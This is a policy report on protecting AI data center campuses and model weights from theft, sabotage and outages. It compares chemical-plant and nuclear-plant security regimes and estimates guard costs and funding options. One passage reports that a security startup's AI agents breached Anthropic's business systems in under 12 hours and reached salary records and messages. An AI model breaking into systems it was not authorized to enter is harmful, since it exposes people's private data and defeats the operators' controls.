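In its 2024 study, RAND judged level five out of reach and expected that reaching it would take years of work and help from the national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a concentrated effort to reach it sooner. The White House's AI Action Plan called for high-security data center standards, but only for military and intelligence use. The American Security Project wrote in June 2026 that these standards had not yet appeared.

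The case for government help at level five is that intelligence agencies have things companies cannot buy. They know attack methods that are still secret. Their staff carry out such operations against other countries and could test a company's defenses in the same way. They also hold records that would make the vetting of a company's employees more thorough. By contrast, a developer can limit network connections, encrypt the weights and monitor the machines that hold them without waiting for permission.

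Some of the strongest measures, such as cutting nearly all links to the outside world, conflict with the business of the campus. A site that only trains models could do this, but one that answers millions of requests an hour has to stay connected. It can still limit how much data leaves the machines that store the weights. A developer that chose not to pursue level five for this reason would be making a commercial choice, even if it described the level as impossible.

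### The company break-ins of October 2026

A campus fence does not protect against intrusions through another company's software. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, used this route in October 2026 to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral's researchers said the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no model weights were exposed and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

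The other incident was at an office. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reported that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Soldiers around the data centers would not have prevented either incident. Spies might learn enough from executives' conversations or internal messages to plan a later theft of weights, so a government that guarded only the campus would leave easier routes open. However, neither intruder is known to have reached the weights, which suggests that the companies protect them better than their payrolls. A company could also fix both weaknesses itself by checking its software suppliers and searching its meeting rooms.

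### Legal limits and unspent money

No private owner has the legal powers to stop an attack by a foreign armed force, since a private company may not run an air defense battery or threaten retaliation. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to drones, whoever flies them. An owner also has only some of the powers needed to stop plots by armed groups. It can defend its site, but only the authorities can send in undercover agents, search homes and arrest people before they set out. The owner can offer to pay for better security at a utility's substation, but it cannot take control of the substation.

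Owners could stop most other threats by spending more on security, including an arsonist at the fence, a small group of armed intruders, a careless supplier or a dishonest technician. They could also pay for backups and reserve sites, which would limit the permanent damage from attacks they cannot prevent. The American Security Project estimates that American data centers need an extra $2 billion of cyber and physical defenses by 2030. This estimate is rough because it draws on a commercial guide to building costs, but it is about a twentieth of the cost of New Carlisle alone. If owners still decline to pay, the government could require them to spend the money instead of supplying guards itself.

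Theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services belongs partly in each group. A developer can legally build nearly all the defenses it needs and could probably afford them. But the people who know what these attackers can do work for the government, so the developer would be building its defenses without that knowledge.

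## Forms of government protection and what each would add

Government help with security can range from a confidential phone call to an air defense battery. The table lists the main forms from lightest to heaviest.

| Form of help | Can a private campus get it under present law? | Losses it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Classified threat warnings | Yes | All three, if the government learns of the plan |
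| Counterintelligence help | Yes, case by case | Theft and insider sabotage |
| Vetting of staff against government files | Not as a general service | Theft and insider sabotage |
| Binding standards with inspection | Only through contracts, leases and similar conditions | All three, depending on the standard |
| Dedicated police response | Yes, from state or local government | Sabotage and theft by intruders |
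| Federal armed guards | Not as a permanent force | Sabotage and theft by intruders |
| Restricted airspace | Not until a proposed federal rule takes effect | Accidents and some sabotage |
| Air defense | Yes, if the president orders it | Sabotage by armed forces |

Sabotage often interrupts service, so most measures against it also reduce loss of service.

### Classified threat warnings

A campus owner cannot collect secret intelligence about its attackers, but the government needs no new law to share what it knows. According to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, CISA has given chemical companies quarterly briefings, some of them classified, and intelligence bulletins. CISA could do the same for AI campuses, since it is also the lead federal agency for the information technology sector.

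A specific warning is valuable because recipients can often respond at little expense. If an agency warned on Monday that saboteurs planned to attack a campus on Wednesday, the developer could copy its latest model weights to another site and start rerouting customers' requests. The owner could call in extra guards, and the sheriff could post officers at the substation. A general notice that data centers face growing danger would give them no specific action to take.

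A classified warning can go only to someone with a security clearance, which the engineers who have to act on it may not have. An agency can often solve this by leaving out how it learned of the threat and passing on only the instruction, such as to replace a particular network device by Friday.

Companies also need to share information with the government, but their legal protection for doing so is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from liability when they shared signs of a cyberattack. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it only until September 30, 2026, the American Security Project reports. Unless Congress has extended it again, a developer that voluntarily reports an intrusion after that date takes a greater legal risk.

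### Counterintelligence help and staff vetting

Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government has been a federal crime since 1996. The FBI can therefore already investigate a suspected theft of model weights, tap a suspect's phone with a court's permission and alert the developer. Intelligence agencies could also test a developer's defenses with its consent, using methods that companies don't know about. None of this requires the government to station personnel at the campus.

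Routinely vetting staff against the government's secret files is harder to arrange. A security clearance would involve a deeper investigation, but the government grants clearances to people who need classified information for their work, and having access to a company's model weights does not qualify someone for one.

The chemical industry had a vetting service from 2015 to 2023. High-risk plants had to check whether anyone with access to their restricted areas was on the government's terrorist watchlist. They could send names to CISA, use another federal vetting program, or accept a badge from one. By July 2023, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people. The service cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person at its final size.

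The Department of Homeland Security considers this kind of vetting an inherently governmental job because only the government has the files. But the service ended when the law behind it expired. CISA officials told GAO that they had no explicit authority to restart it in its previous form, and had not formally assessed whether they could offer a voluntary version. GAO recommended that CISA develop one and seek new legislation if necessary, but CISA did not agree.

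If CISA concluded that its general duties allowed voluntary vetting at chemical plants, the same reasoning should cover data centers, because the law gives every sector's lead agency similar duties. Checking workers against a terrorist watchlist would help against sabotage but much less against theft, since an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be on the list. To catch that engineer, officials would have to search counterintelligence files and tell a private employer something about the result. Congress would probably have to authorize such a service and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

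### Standards for chemical plants that Congress let expire

A binding security standard would require owners to adopt protections that they could adopt voluntarily but may be unwilling to. The government already imposes some standards as a customer. Cloud services that run federal agencies' AI systems must meet the physical and cyber requirements of the FedRAMP program. The American Security Project notes that these rules do not extend to commercial AI data centers in general, so a campus that sells nothing to the government does not have to follow them.

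For a standard that applied to every large campus, Congress could copy the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007. The program worked in four steps:

1. A company told CISA if it held certain dangerous chemicals above set amounts.
2. CISA decided which facilities were high-risk. In 2023 it had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities.
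3. The owner wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, on matters such as the perimeter, access, staff vetting and cybersecurity.
4. Inspectors visited about every two years and could order the owner to correct failings.

A performance standard sets the result and lets the owner choose the method. It might require a plant to detect anyone crossing its perimeter without specifying cameras or patrols. This would suit AI campuses, whose layouts differ widely. Whether a campus is covered could depend on how much computing it has or whether it holds a developer's most advanced model weights, instead of on a quantity of chlorine, as at a chemical plant.

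Congress had given the program an expiry date, and its authority ended on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* says the agency can no longer inspect companies or make them follow their security plans. In September 2026, GAO still described the program as discontinued.

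The remaining chemical security support is voluntary and has shrunk. CISA expanded a free service called ChemLock after the lapse, then had to limit its on-site help in 2025. CISA staff available for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one fiscal year. Company representatives told GAO that they had less contact with the agency and had lost the experts they used to call.

Nobody has measured how much less secure the plants became. CISA never assessed the effects of the lapse, and GAO could not readily review CISA's old inspection data in their current form. Under the program, inspectors had found problems such as missing background checks and intrusion alarms that nobody monitored. This suggests that some owners neglect even basic security unless someone checks, though it is weak evidence about AI companies, which have far more money and more to lose from theft. The lapse offers a clearer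 lesson for drafting a law to protect AI campuses. If the authority to set standards expires automatically, one senator can end it by delaying a vote, even when nearly everyone else supports it.

### The design basis threat at nuclear power plants

Commercial nuclear plants have a much stricter system. The owner employs and pays the guards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat, which it defines as a general description of the attackers a plant must defend against "with high assurance".

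The public version of the design basis threat describes the attackers in broad terms. A classified version adds details such as their weapons and ammunition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a review from January 2014, the NRC's 2007 revision assumes attackers who:

- know which equipment to destroy, and are willing to kill or die
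- can split into teams and enter from several directions
- may arrive by land or water
- may have help from an insider
- may combine a vehicle bomb with another assault

The owner uses this description to identify groups of safety equipment, called target sets, that attackers would need to destroy to cause a release of radioactivity. It then arranges barriers, alarms and guards to stop attackers before they can destroy a target set. A plant has three zones: an outer buffer under the owner's control, a protected area open to some employees and escorted visitors, and an innermost vital area with the tightest access rules.

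The design basis threat is deliberately smaller than the worst imaginable attack. When the NRC strengthened it in 2003, the agency described it as "the largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to defeat under existing law. The owner is therefore responsible for handling attacks only up to that level, and larger ones require outside help.

Critics have long argued that the NRC sets the boundary too low. They told Congress's researchers that the design basis threat left out weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and did not reflect the worst threat that intelligence agencies considered credible. In 2009 the agency's staff proposed assuming more capable attackers, but the commissioners rejected it in a tied vote. Critics also objected that the rules required only ten security personnel on duty. The industry replied that plants had about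 75 guards each, spread over several shifts, and could call on outside forces.

A design basis threat, which is a written description of the attackers a site must defend against, would give an AI campus's owner and government officials the same standard for judging its guard force. Without one, they could keep disagreeing about how many guards are enough, since officials can always imagine a bigger attack than the one the owner has prepared for.

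### How the NRC tests the guards

The NRC tests the guards through mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. Pretend attackers try to reach the vital area and simulate destroying a target set. The agency began these inspections in 1991. After September 11, 2001, it held them at each plant every three years instead of every eight, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

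The exercises have exposed weaknesses that a paperwork review could miss. In 2012 the NRC carried out 23 of these inspections and found deficiencies in 11, most of them minor. In one exercise, the mock attackers damaged or destroyed a complete target set. A plant that fails this way must promptly improve its security.

The NRC is now loosening the system. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to hand the exercises over to plant owners by 2028, with the agency observing. *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) states that the NRC will keep the power to approve each scenario. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency will also still choose the target, and that the owners' knowledge of their buildings will make the attacks more realistic. The agency will stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective, so that both sides focus on learning. Annual hours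 for routine security inspections at a plant will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170.

*Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which the NRC proposed in June, would make further changes. The current rules require at least ten armed responders. Under the proposal, each plant would work out its own number and could rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely on them with the commission's approval. Plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.

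The NRC argues that good technology and experienced guard forces have made such detailed rules unnecessary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the proposed changes are meant to save owners money and would make plants more vulnerable to an attack that could cause a reactor meltdown. The NRC expected to publish the final rule on January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

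Anyone who proposes "nuclear-style" security for AI campuses should therefore specify which version. The feature most worth copying is mock attacks run by an outsider. An owner that plans its own mock attack has a reason to make it easy for its guards to defeat, and an AI company would too.

### Attack by an enemy state

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts nuclear plant owners from having to include design features or other measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1967.

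The NRC reads the rule narrowly, although "other person," taken literally, might excuse an owner from defending against terrorists. The agency says the rule was meant to clarify that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that usually only a foreign military could carry out. Owners therefore have to prepare for a team with rifles and a truck bomb but not for a missile.

The regulation relieves the owner of a duty but does not require the government to defend any particular plant. The NRC leaves active defense against air attack to the military and other federal organizations, which decide where to place their aircraft and missiles.

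But the owner still has to prepare for the damage. After 2001 the NRC ordered every nuclear plant to plan how it would keep the reactor and spent fuel cool if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site, whether or not an aircraft caused it. The equivalent for an AI campus would be a duty to keep copies of the weights elsewhere and have a tested plan for moving essential work, neither of which requires the owner to have air defenses.

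### A dedicated police response

Local governments can give a campus a dedicated police response without a new federal law, and police have powers that the owner's guards lack. A sheriff could assign a team to the campus and teach its members the layout and whom to contact in advance. The owner could pay for the team if state law allows.

Governments could go further and let AI companies employ their own police officers, as railroads do. A state commissions a railroad's officers, and federal law lets them use police powers in other states where the railroad has property. A similar law for large AI sites could help at Colossus 2, whose computers and turbines are in different states. Congress could instead create a federal force like Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary.

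How much any police force adds depends on whether it can arrive before intruders do their damage. Suppose a camera detects intruders at the fence, and they need seven minutes to reach the cooling plant and wreck it. Guards who arrive in four minutes can stop them, but police who arrive in 15 can only try to catch them on the way out. If the owner adds barriers that take another ten minutes to get through, the intruders need 17 minutes and the police arrive in time.

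Barriers and police therefore depend on each other. This is also the main difficulty with the NRC's proposal to let plants rely entirely on outside forces, since those plants would need barriers that could delay attackers for as long as the forces take to drive there. At an AI campus, much of the cooling and electrical equipment stands outdoors, and someone with a rifle could damage it from beyond the fence unless the owner also puts up walls or screens.

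A quicker police response reduces sabotage and theft by intruders. It does nothing about remote theft, and it shortens an outage only if police and the operator have agreed on how to let repair crews back in.

### Guards whom the government pays

The Department of Energy pays for the guards at nuclear weapons sites, who usually work for a contractor. They protect the government's own weapons, nuclear material and secrets. Like the NRC, the department bases its defenses on a design basis threat, but its sites have no private owner to bear the cost.

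The Atomic Energy Act lets the department authorize contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. They may arrest someone for a federal offense committed in front of them, or for a federal felony if they have reasonable grounds. The act also sets three limits:

- The guards must be on official duty.
- A contractor's guard can arrest only a suspect who is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it.
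- The offense must involve government property in the department's care or a crime under the Atomic Energy Act itself.

Their rules on force are also unusual. In most states, a private guard may use deadly force only to protect people. The department's regulations also allow it as a last resort to prevent the theft or sabotage of a nuclear weapon, or of substantial amounts of weapons-usable material.

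Public money and special powers do not guarantee good security. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge. They reached the wall of the building that stores highly enriched uranium before a guard confronted them. The site had expensive sensors and a heavily armed guard force, but alarms had been unreliable for so long that staff had grown used to ignoring them.

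The department cannot send these guards to New Carlisle, because their powers depend on a connection to government property or nuclear crimes. Congress would have to pass a law extending those powers to private AI sites, and decide whether to allow deadly force to protect computers. In an emergency, a governor could send the National Guard without such a law, as several did at nuclear plants after September 11. The troops can protect a site for a few dangerous weeks, but they have other jobs.

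Since the owner of a gigawatt campus can already hire a large armed force, federal guards would mainly add legal authority, heavier weapons and a link to federal command. These matter much more against a well-armed team trying to destroy the site than against the theft of model weights.

### Restricted airspace

In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create a process for owners of important sites to request limits on drone flights overhead. *Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), published in May, proposes such a process. The FAA took comments until July 6 and does not appear to have issued a final rule.

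The proposal would cover only sites that meet the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, and it adds criteria for each sector. A data center could apply if its loss could debilitate national security, defense or critical government operations because other sectors depend on its data or platforms. It could also apply if a disruption could seriously harm several other sectors across a region or the country. A campus that serves hospitals and banks might qualify, but one that only trains models would have difficulty meeting these criteria.

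The owner would have to show how drones could harm the site and what it had already done about the danger. The FAA would then ask for public comments before deciding. A standard restriction would normally reach 400 feet above the ground. Many commercial operators could still fly drones across the site if they broadcast the drone's identity, notified the site and took the shortest practicable route. The FAA could impose a stricter restriction for five years at sites that face a credible threat and have the support of a federal security agency or the military.

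The restriction would mainly keep away hobbyists and careless pilots, so that guards and police could treat any remaining drone as suspicious. A saboteur would ignore it, and the FAA says explicitly that it would not authorize the site's owner to jam, seize or destroy a drone.

Police have recently gained some of that power. The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, opened a way for state and local officers to disable or destroy drones that credibly threaten people or critical infrastructure, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. Federal agencies published the detailed rules on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). This helps a campus only if trained officers with the right equipment are nearby when the drone appears, because a small drone can cross the site in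 under a minute.

The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, would give some owners the power directly. Trained and certified guards could use approved equipment against a credible threat at sites that the Secretary of Homeland Security designates as high-risk. The secretary would have to include nuclear plants and key parts of the power grid, but an AI campus would qualify only if the secretary added it. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027, and the authority it grants would end in September 2031.

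This bill would give owners one of the few protections they cannot buy, and their guards are already on site. A jammed drone may fall on someone, or the jamming may disrupt other aircraft, so certification and coordination with the FAA are sensible conditions.

### Air defense

Only the armed forces can defend a campus against missiles or large military drones. The president needs no new law to order them to repel a foreign attack on American territory. An owner could ask for an air-defense battery beside its campus, but the military would have to weigh that request against the needs of bases, cities and troops overseas. No foreign armed force has attacked an American AI campus, so a permanent battery would be hard to justify today.

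Air defense protects only against the destruction of buildings and equipment and so reduces the resulting outages. It does not stop someone from copying the weights over a network or prevent a failed software update from shutting down the service.

### A sample division of duties for a gigawatt campus

Governments could start as the nuclear system does, by writing down the attack that the owner must defeat and making the state responsible for everything beyond it. For an AI campus, that attack might involve eight attackers in two teams, with rifles, homemade explosives, small drones and help from one employee. Eight is the number of people charged over the alleged plot against the White House event in June 2026. The exact number matters less than having one that officials can test and revise.

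| Danger | The owner's duty | The government's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Armed intruders within the written threat | Hire, train and pay enough guards to stop them | Write the threat, choose targets for mock attacks and judge the results |
| A larger armed group | Delay it and call for help | Investigate plots, send armed police and take command |
| Attack on an outside substation | Arrange backup power and a second supply route | Patrol public roads and require the utility to secure its equipment |
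| Small drones | Screen exposed equipment and report sightings | Stop the drones, or certify the owner's guards to do so |
| Attack by a foreign armed force | Keep copies elsewhere and a tested recovery plan | Deter the attack and defend against it |
| Disloyal employees | Limit access and require two people to approve copying | Check people in the most sensitive jobs against secret files |
| Theft by a foreign intelligence service | Build and run the defenses | Share secret attack methods and test the defenses |
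| Storms and equipment failures | Maintain spare capacity and serve essential users first | Help restore outside power and roads |

Much of this could begin by agreement between the government and the company. The government can already share warnings, join exercises and test a willing company's defenses. Congress would have to legislate to make the owner's duties binding on private land, create a staff vetting service that uses counterintelligence files, and let guards stop drones.

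### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Requiring every AI campus to meet the nuclear standard would often cost more than the harm it prevented. The demand for high assurance is justified at every nuclear plant because, if attackers destroy a reactor's cooling, people miles away may have to leave their homes, and some may die. A campus holds no radioactive material, and its chips shut down if the cooling is destroyed. The public is then harmed only by the loss of services, which the developer may be able to provide from elsewhere.

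Damage to an AI campus can also be partial. If saboteurs wreck one of Abilene's eight buildings, the other seven may still work, whereas a nuclear plant's guards have to keep attackers from disabling all the equipment in even one target set. A campus owner could reasonably guard its transformers heavily and accept the risk of losing one hall of computers.

The NRC enforces its rules through reactor licenses, and data centers have no equivalent. The chemical program is probably the better legal model for a campus because it let Congress establish inspections and enforceable orders without licensing the industry.

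The comparison is weakest for model weights. An owner can discover a theft of uranium by weighing and counting what remains, but this check doesn't work for weights because copying them leaves the original untouched. Weights can also be harder to guard, since they may sit on machines at several sites and a thief needs only one copy. If a developer keeps the same weights at five sites, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of resisting a determined attempt during a year, the chance that all five resist is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. If one site has only a 90 percent chance, the combined chance falls to about 86 percent.

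Extra copies therefore protect the model from destruction but give thieves more places to try, a tradeoff that nuclear plant owners don't face. A security rule that applied only to gigawatt campuses would miss smaller sites with the same weights, so any standard against theft should apply wherever the developer stores the weights.

It would also be a mistake for Congress to apply the wording of 10 CFR 50.13 to theft, because the rule excuses owners from preparing for attacks by an enemy state, and the most dangerous thieves of model weights work for foreign governments. Excusing the owner makes sense for missiles, because the owner has no lawful way to respond to them. But the developer controls the machines, passwords and network that foreign hackers would target, and no army can secure them in its place. Responsibility should therefore be divided according to what the owner and the government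 can each do, regardless of who sends the attacker.

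## What state protection would cost and who would pay

The government pays for armed guards at its nuclear weapons sites, and private owners pay for them at nuclear power plants. Spending at both gives an idea of what guarding a gigawatt AI campus might cost.

### Security budgets at nuclear sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has $1.245 billion for physical security in fiscal year 2026 and requested $1.306 billion for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The money protects more than 6,000 buildings and 60,000 people, mainly at eight sites. Divided among those eight sites, the 2026 funding averages about $156 million per site.

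Guard forces take $666 million, a little over half of the 2026 budget. That is roughly $300,000 for each of the more than 2,200 officers, including training, weapons and vehicles as well as pay. The rest covers items such as alarms, barriers, counter-drone equipment and staff vetting. Cybersecurity has a separate budget.

Congress had not settled the 2027 amount by mid-July. House appropriators had proposed 17 percent less for the whole agency than the president requested, and Senate appropriators had not produced a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

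Nuclear power plants spend much less on security. It accounts for about 7 percent of their generating costs, and labor is half of that, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Physical Security*. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2024), the industry's trade association, put the average generating cost in 2023 at $31.76 per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 92 percent of the time would produce about 8.1 million megawatt-hours a year for $256 million. Its security would cost about $18 million a year, including $9 million for labor.

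An older staff count gives a similar order of magnitude. Around 2016, the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cited an estimate of 9,000 security personnel at 61 plants, or nearly 150 per plant. If they all earned about $52,000, the average wage for security staff employed directly by the industry, their pay would come to $7.7 million per plant. The two estimates agree only roughly because many plants have more than one reactor and the wage figure excludes benefits and training.

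Much of the expense comes from keeping armed guards on site at all hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) found potential savings of $200 million to $400 million in present value at new types of reactor. Most of this would come from employing fewer armed responders and moving a backup alarm station off site. An AI campus might likewise spend less over time on walls that slow intruders than on a larger guard force.

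### The $2 billion estimate

The American Security Project's estimate of at least $2 billion in added defenses by 2030 is the most prominent figure for the national cost, but it has no visible basis.

The only source the American Security Project cites for the $2 billion figure is Encor Advisors' *How Much Does a Data Center Cost?*, a guide for Canadian companies deciding whether to build or rent. Three days before the cited version, the guide contained neither that figure nor any total for security spending. It mentioned only that security systems and certifications can be a substantial expense. The group may have calculated the figure from the guide's construction costs, but it does not show how.

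The $2 billion estimate also looks small if it is meant to include guards. Divided among the more than 60 large sites in Epoch AI's data, it comes to about $33 million per site for the whole period to 2030. That could pay for fences, cameras and some network security, but it would not sustain a large armed force for long.

### The cost of guarding one campus

A cost estimate for a single campus requires assumptions about the number of guard posts, the number of officers needed to keep each post filled, and the cost per officer.

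Suppose a campus has 30 posts: four at the gates, two in the alarm room, eight on patrol, six beside the electrical and cooling equipment, and ten in an armed response team. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A full-time officer is paid for 2,080 hours but spends about 330 of them on leave, sick or in training, which leaves about 1,750 hours at the post. Each post therefore needs five officers, and the campus needs 150.

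A private officer might cost $150,000 a year in total, while one at the NNSA's average would cost $300,000. The table compares the yearly totals with Epoch AI's estimate of $39.3 billion for New Carlisle.

| Case | Officers | Yearly cost | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 posts, private guards | 150 | $22.5 million | 0.06% |
| 30 posts, guards at NNSA cost | 150 | $45 million | 0.11% |
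| 30 posts, guards at NNSA cost, plus other physical security | 150 | $84 million | 0.21% |
| 60 posts, guards at NNSA cost | 300 | $90 million | 0.23% |

The third case assumes that guards take the same share of the security budget as at the NNSA. The resulting estimate is probably too high because a campus has no nuclear material to measure and account for.

These are yearly costs compared with a one-time investment. Over ten years, the second case would add up to $450 million, or 1.1 percent of the construction cost. Much of the $39.3 billion is for chips, and the share is higher without them. A new data center without chips costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. For a one-gigawatt site, the yearly $45 million would be between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of that cost.

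The owner can afford the guards on any of these assumptions. The government's costs would grow with each campus it agreed to protect. Placing 150 officers at each of a dozen campuses would cost $540 million a year and require 1,800 officers, almost as many as the NNSA has for the nuclear weapons complex.

Recruiting officers for a new federal force to protect AI campuses could be harder than funding it. The NNSA has had trouble recruiting and keeping the federal agents who transport nuclear weapons, and in early fiscal year 2026 it got approval for a 10 percent pay supplement on top of a general raise of 3.8 percent. The new force would probably compete for the same people.

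### Payment by the owner, by a fee or by taxpayers

It makes sense for the owner to pay for measures that mainly protect its own site, such as guards, fences and backup power. An owner that pays directly has a reason to compare the price of another patrol with that of a stronger wall. But it will tend to buy only as much security as its own losses justify, even if an attack would also hurt the public. A binding standard can correct this without shifting the bill to taxpayers.

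A fee is better for services that many campuses share, such as inspectors and mock attackers. The average nuclear plant paid $22 million in fees to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017). An AI program could be much cheaper because it would not review reactor safety. If a dozen campuses each paid $3 million a year, the $36 million could fund 120 inspectors and specialists at $300,000 each.

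A fee could also make the program less vulnerable to the budget cuts that have shrunk CISA, if Congress let the agency keep the money. But an agency that depends on fees may hesitate to drop an unnecessary inspection, and the companies that pay them will press it to keep them low.

The Department of Energy charges outside customers of its nuclear weapons laboratories and plants a share of the ordinary security costs. If a project needs dedicated guards for a long period, the department charges that customer directly. It expects to recover $52.6 million this way in fiscal year 2027. It could use the same method for AI companies that lease its land.

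Taxpayers have the strongest reason to pay for work that protects the whole country, such as foreign intelligence, criminal investigations and air defense. Charging for threat warnings would be particularly unwise, because a company might decline to buy a warning that would also have protected its customers. The public should also pay if the government wants more protection than the owner's share of the risk justifies, for example because the campus does military work.

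The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* of March 2026 is a precedent for making AI companies pay the public costs of their data centers. Signatories agree to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay for the new lines and grid upgrades that serve them. They also agree to pay for that power and equipment whether or not they use it, so that households don't have to pay for them if a project fails.

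The pledge does not mention security, but its promise to keep paying for unused power would also work well for security costs. If a county hires 20 deputies for a campus that closes three years later, a contract could require the owner to keep paying for them until the county can reassign them. But a voluntary pledge would be a weak way to secure such payments. This one sets no penalty for companies that break it, and they still have to negotiate the actual electricity rates with utilities and states. A lease, a local agreement or a law would be easier to enforce.

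### Less private spending

Free state protection could lead owners to spend less on their own security. If an owner plans to spend $45 million a year on guards and the government supplies an equivalent force, the owner can cancel that spending. The campus is then no safer, and taxpayers have in effect given the company $45 million a year. An owner might also build in a more dangerous place, or keep less spare capacity, because it expects the state to deal with the consequences.

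This objection applies most strongly to help that replaces something the owner could buy, and much less to classified warnings or vetting staff against secret files, which have no private substitute. The government can also require the owner to meet a written standard before receiving help, and test whether the owner has met it.

The nuclear industry shows that owners may try to reduce security even when they pay for it themselves. In *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the industry of pressing its regulator to ease security inspections to cut costs. Many plants were under financial pressure at the time, and *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (Yadav, Prescott and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that 63 of 79 plants studied lost money in 2016.

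AI companies currently have far more money to spend on security, but a fall in demand for computing could change that quickly. If Congress set a security standard while the companies had money, it would matter most if they later needed to cut spending.

### Secrecy and local review

People who live near a campus have good reason to ask how much water it will use, how noisy its turbines are, or what tax breaks the county has offered. A company with official protection could answer that these details are security secrets.

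Since 2002, federal law has let companies give the Department of Homeland Security information about the weaknesses of critical infrastructure on the understanding that it will not become public. This protection does not cover information that a local government obtains independently, such as the water demand in a permit application.

Critical infrastructure status also does not remove local control over land use. The American Security Project notes that federal laws cannot substitute for local zoning approvals, and that state utility commissions control many decisions about the power supply. A county can still refuse a permit if the developer won't say how much water the campus needs.

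Officials can usually publish what residents need to know without revealing what an attacker needs. Residents need to know the campus's yearly water use and how loud its generators are, but not the guards' schedule or which cable an attacker could cut to stop the generators. The location of a new substation is a harder case because it matters to both groups. But anyone driving past can see a substation, so leaving it out of the planning documents would do more to weaken public review than to prevent sabotage.

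State protection could make information about physical intrusions at data centers easier to get. The American Security Project says companies rarely report these intrusions, which makes it hard to judge how common they are. The government could require confidential reports and publish yearly totals without naming the sites.

### Trespass laws and protest

Several states raised the penalties for trespassing at pipelines and other critical infrastructure after the protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline in 2016 and 2017. If states treated AI campuses the same way, a protester who carried a banner across the property line could face a penalty meant for saboteurs. Even people who planned to protest from the public road might stay home if they were unsure where the property line was.

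If the federal government made AI data centers a critical infrastructure sector, state trespass laws that protect critical infrastructure would not automatically cover them, because each state legislature decides what counts as critical infrastructure under its own law. But legislators could easily cite the federal status as a reason to add data centers.

Supporters of tougher laws can argue that guards and police have little time to tell a protester from an attacker once someone is inside the fence. That is a good reason for trespassing to be illegal, as it already is, but a weak reason for long trespassing sentences, since anyone who plants a bomb or sets fire to a transformer already faces serious felony charges. Legislators who want a special offense can limit it to people who intend to cause damage or who enter areas where they could endanger others.

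### An advantage for the largest firms

Security has fixed costs, so a uniform standard would burden small data centers more. A security force costing $45 million a year would equal about 0.1 percent of New Carlisle's construction cost but 4.5 percent of a $1 billion data center's. A small company might have to sell its site or rent from a larger rival. The American Security Project argues that overlapping rules already encourage concentration, which creates single points of failure for the whole country.

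A standard could cost less at sites that already have good security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that one of its older security rules would cost all nuclear power plant sites combined about $116 million up front and $39 million a year, with the annual cost well under $1 million per site. Regulators could also limit the guard requirement to sites whose loss would seriously harm the public. A smaller site that stores advanced model weights would still need strong protection against theft, but mostly through network and access controls rather than armed patrols.

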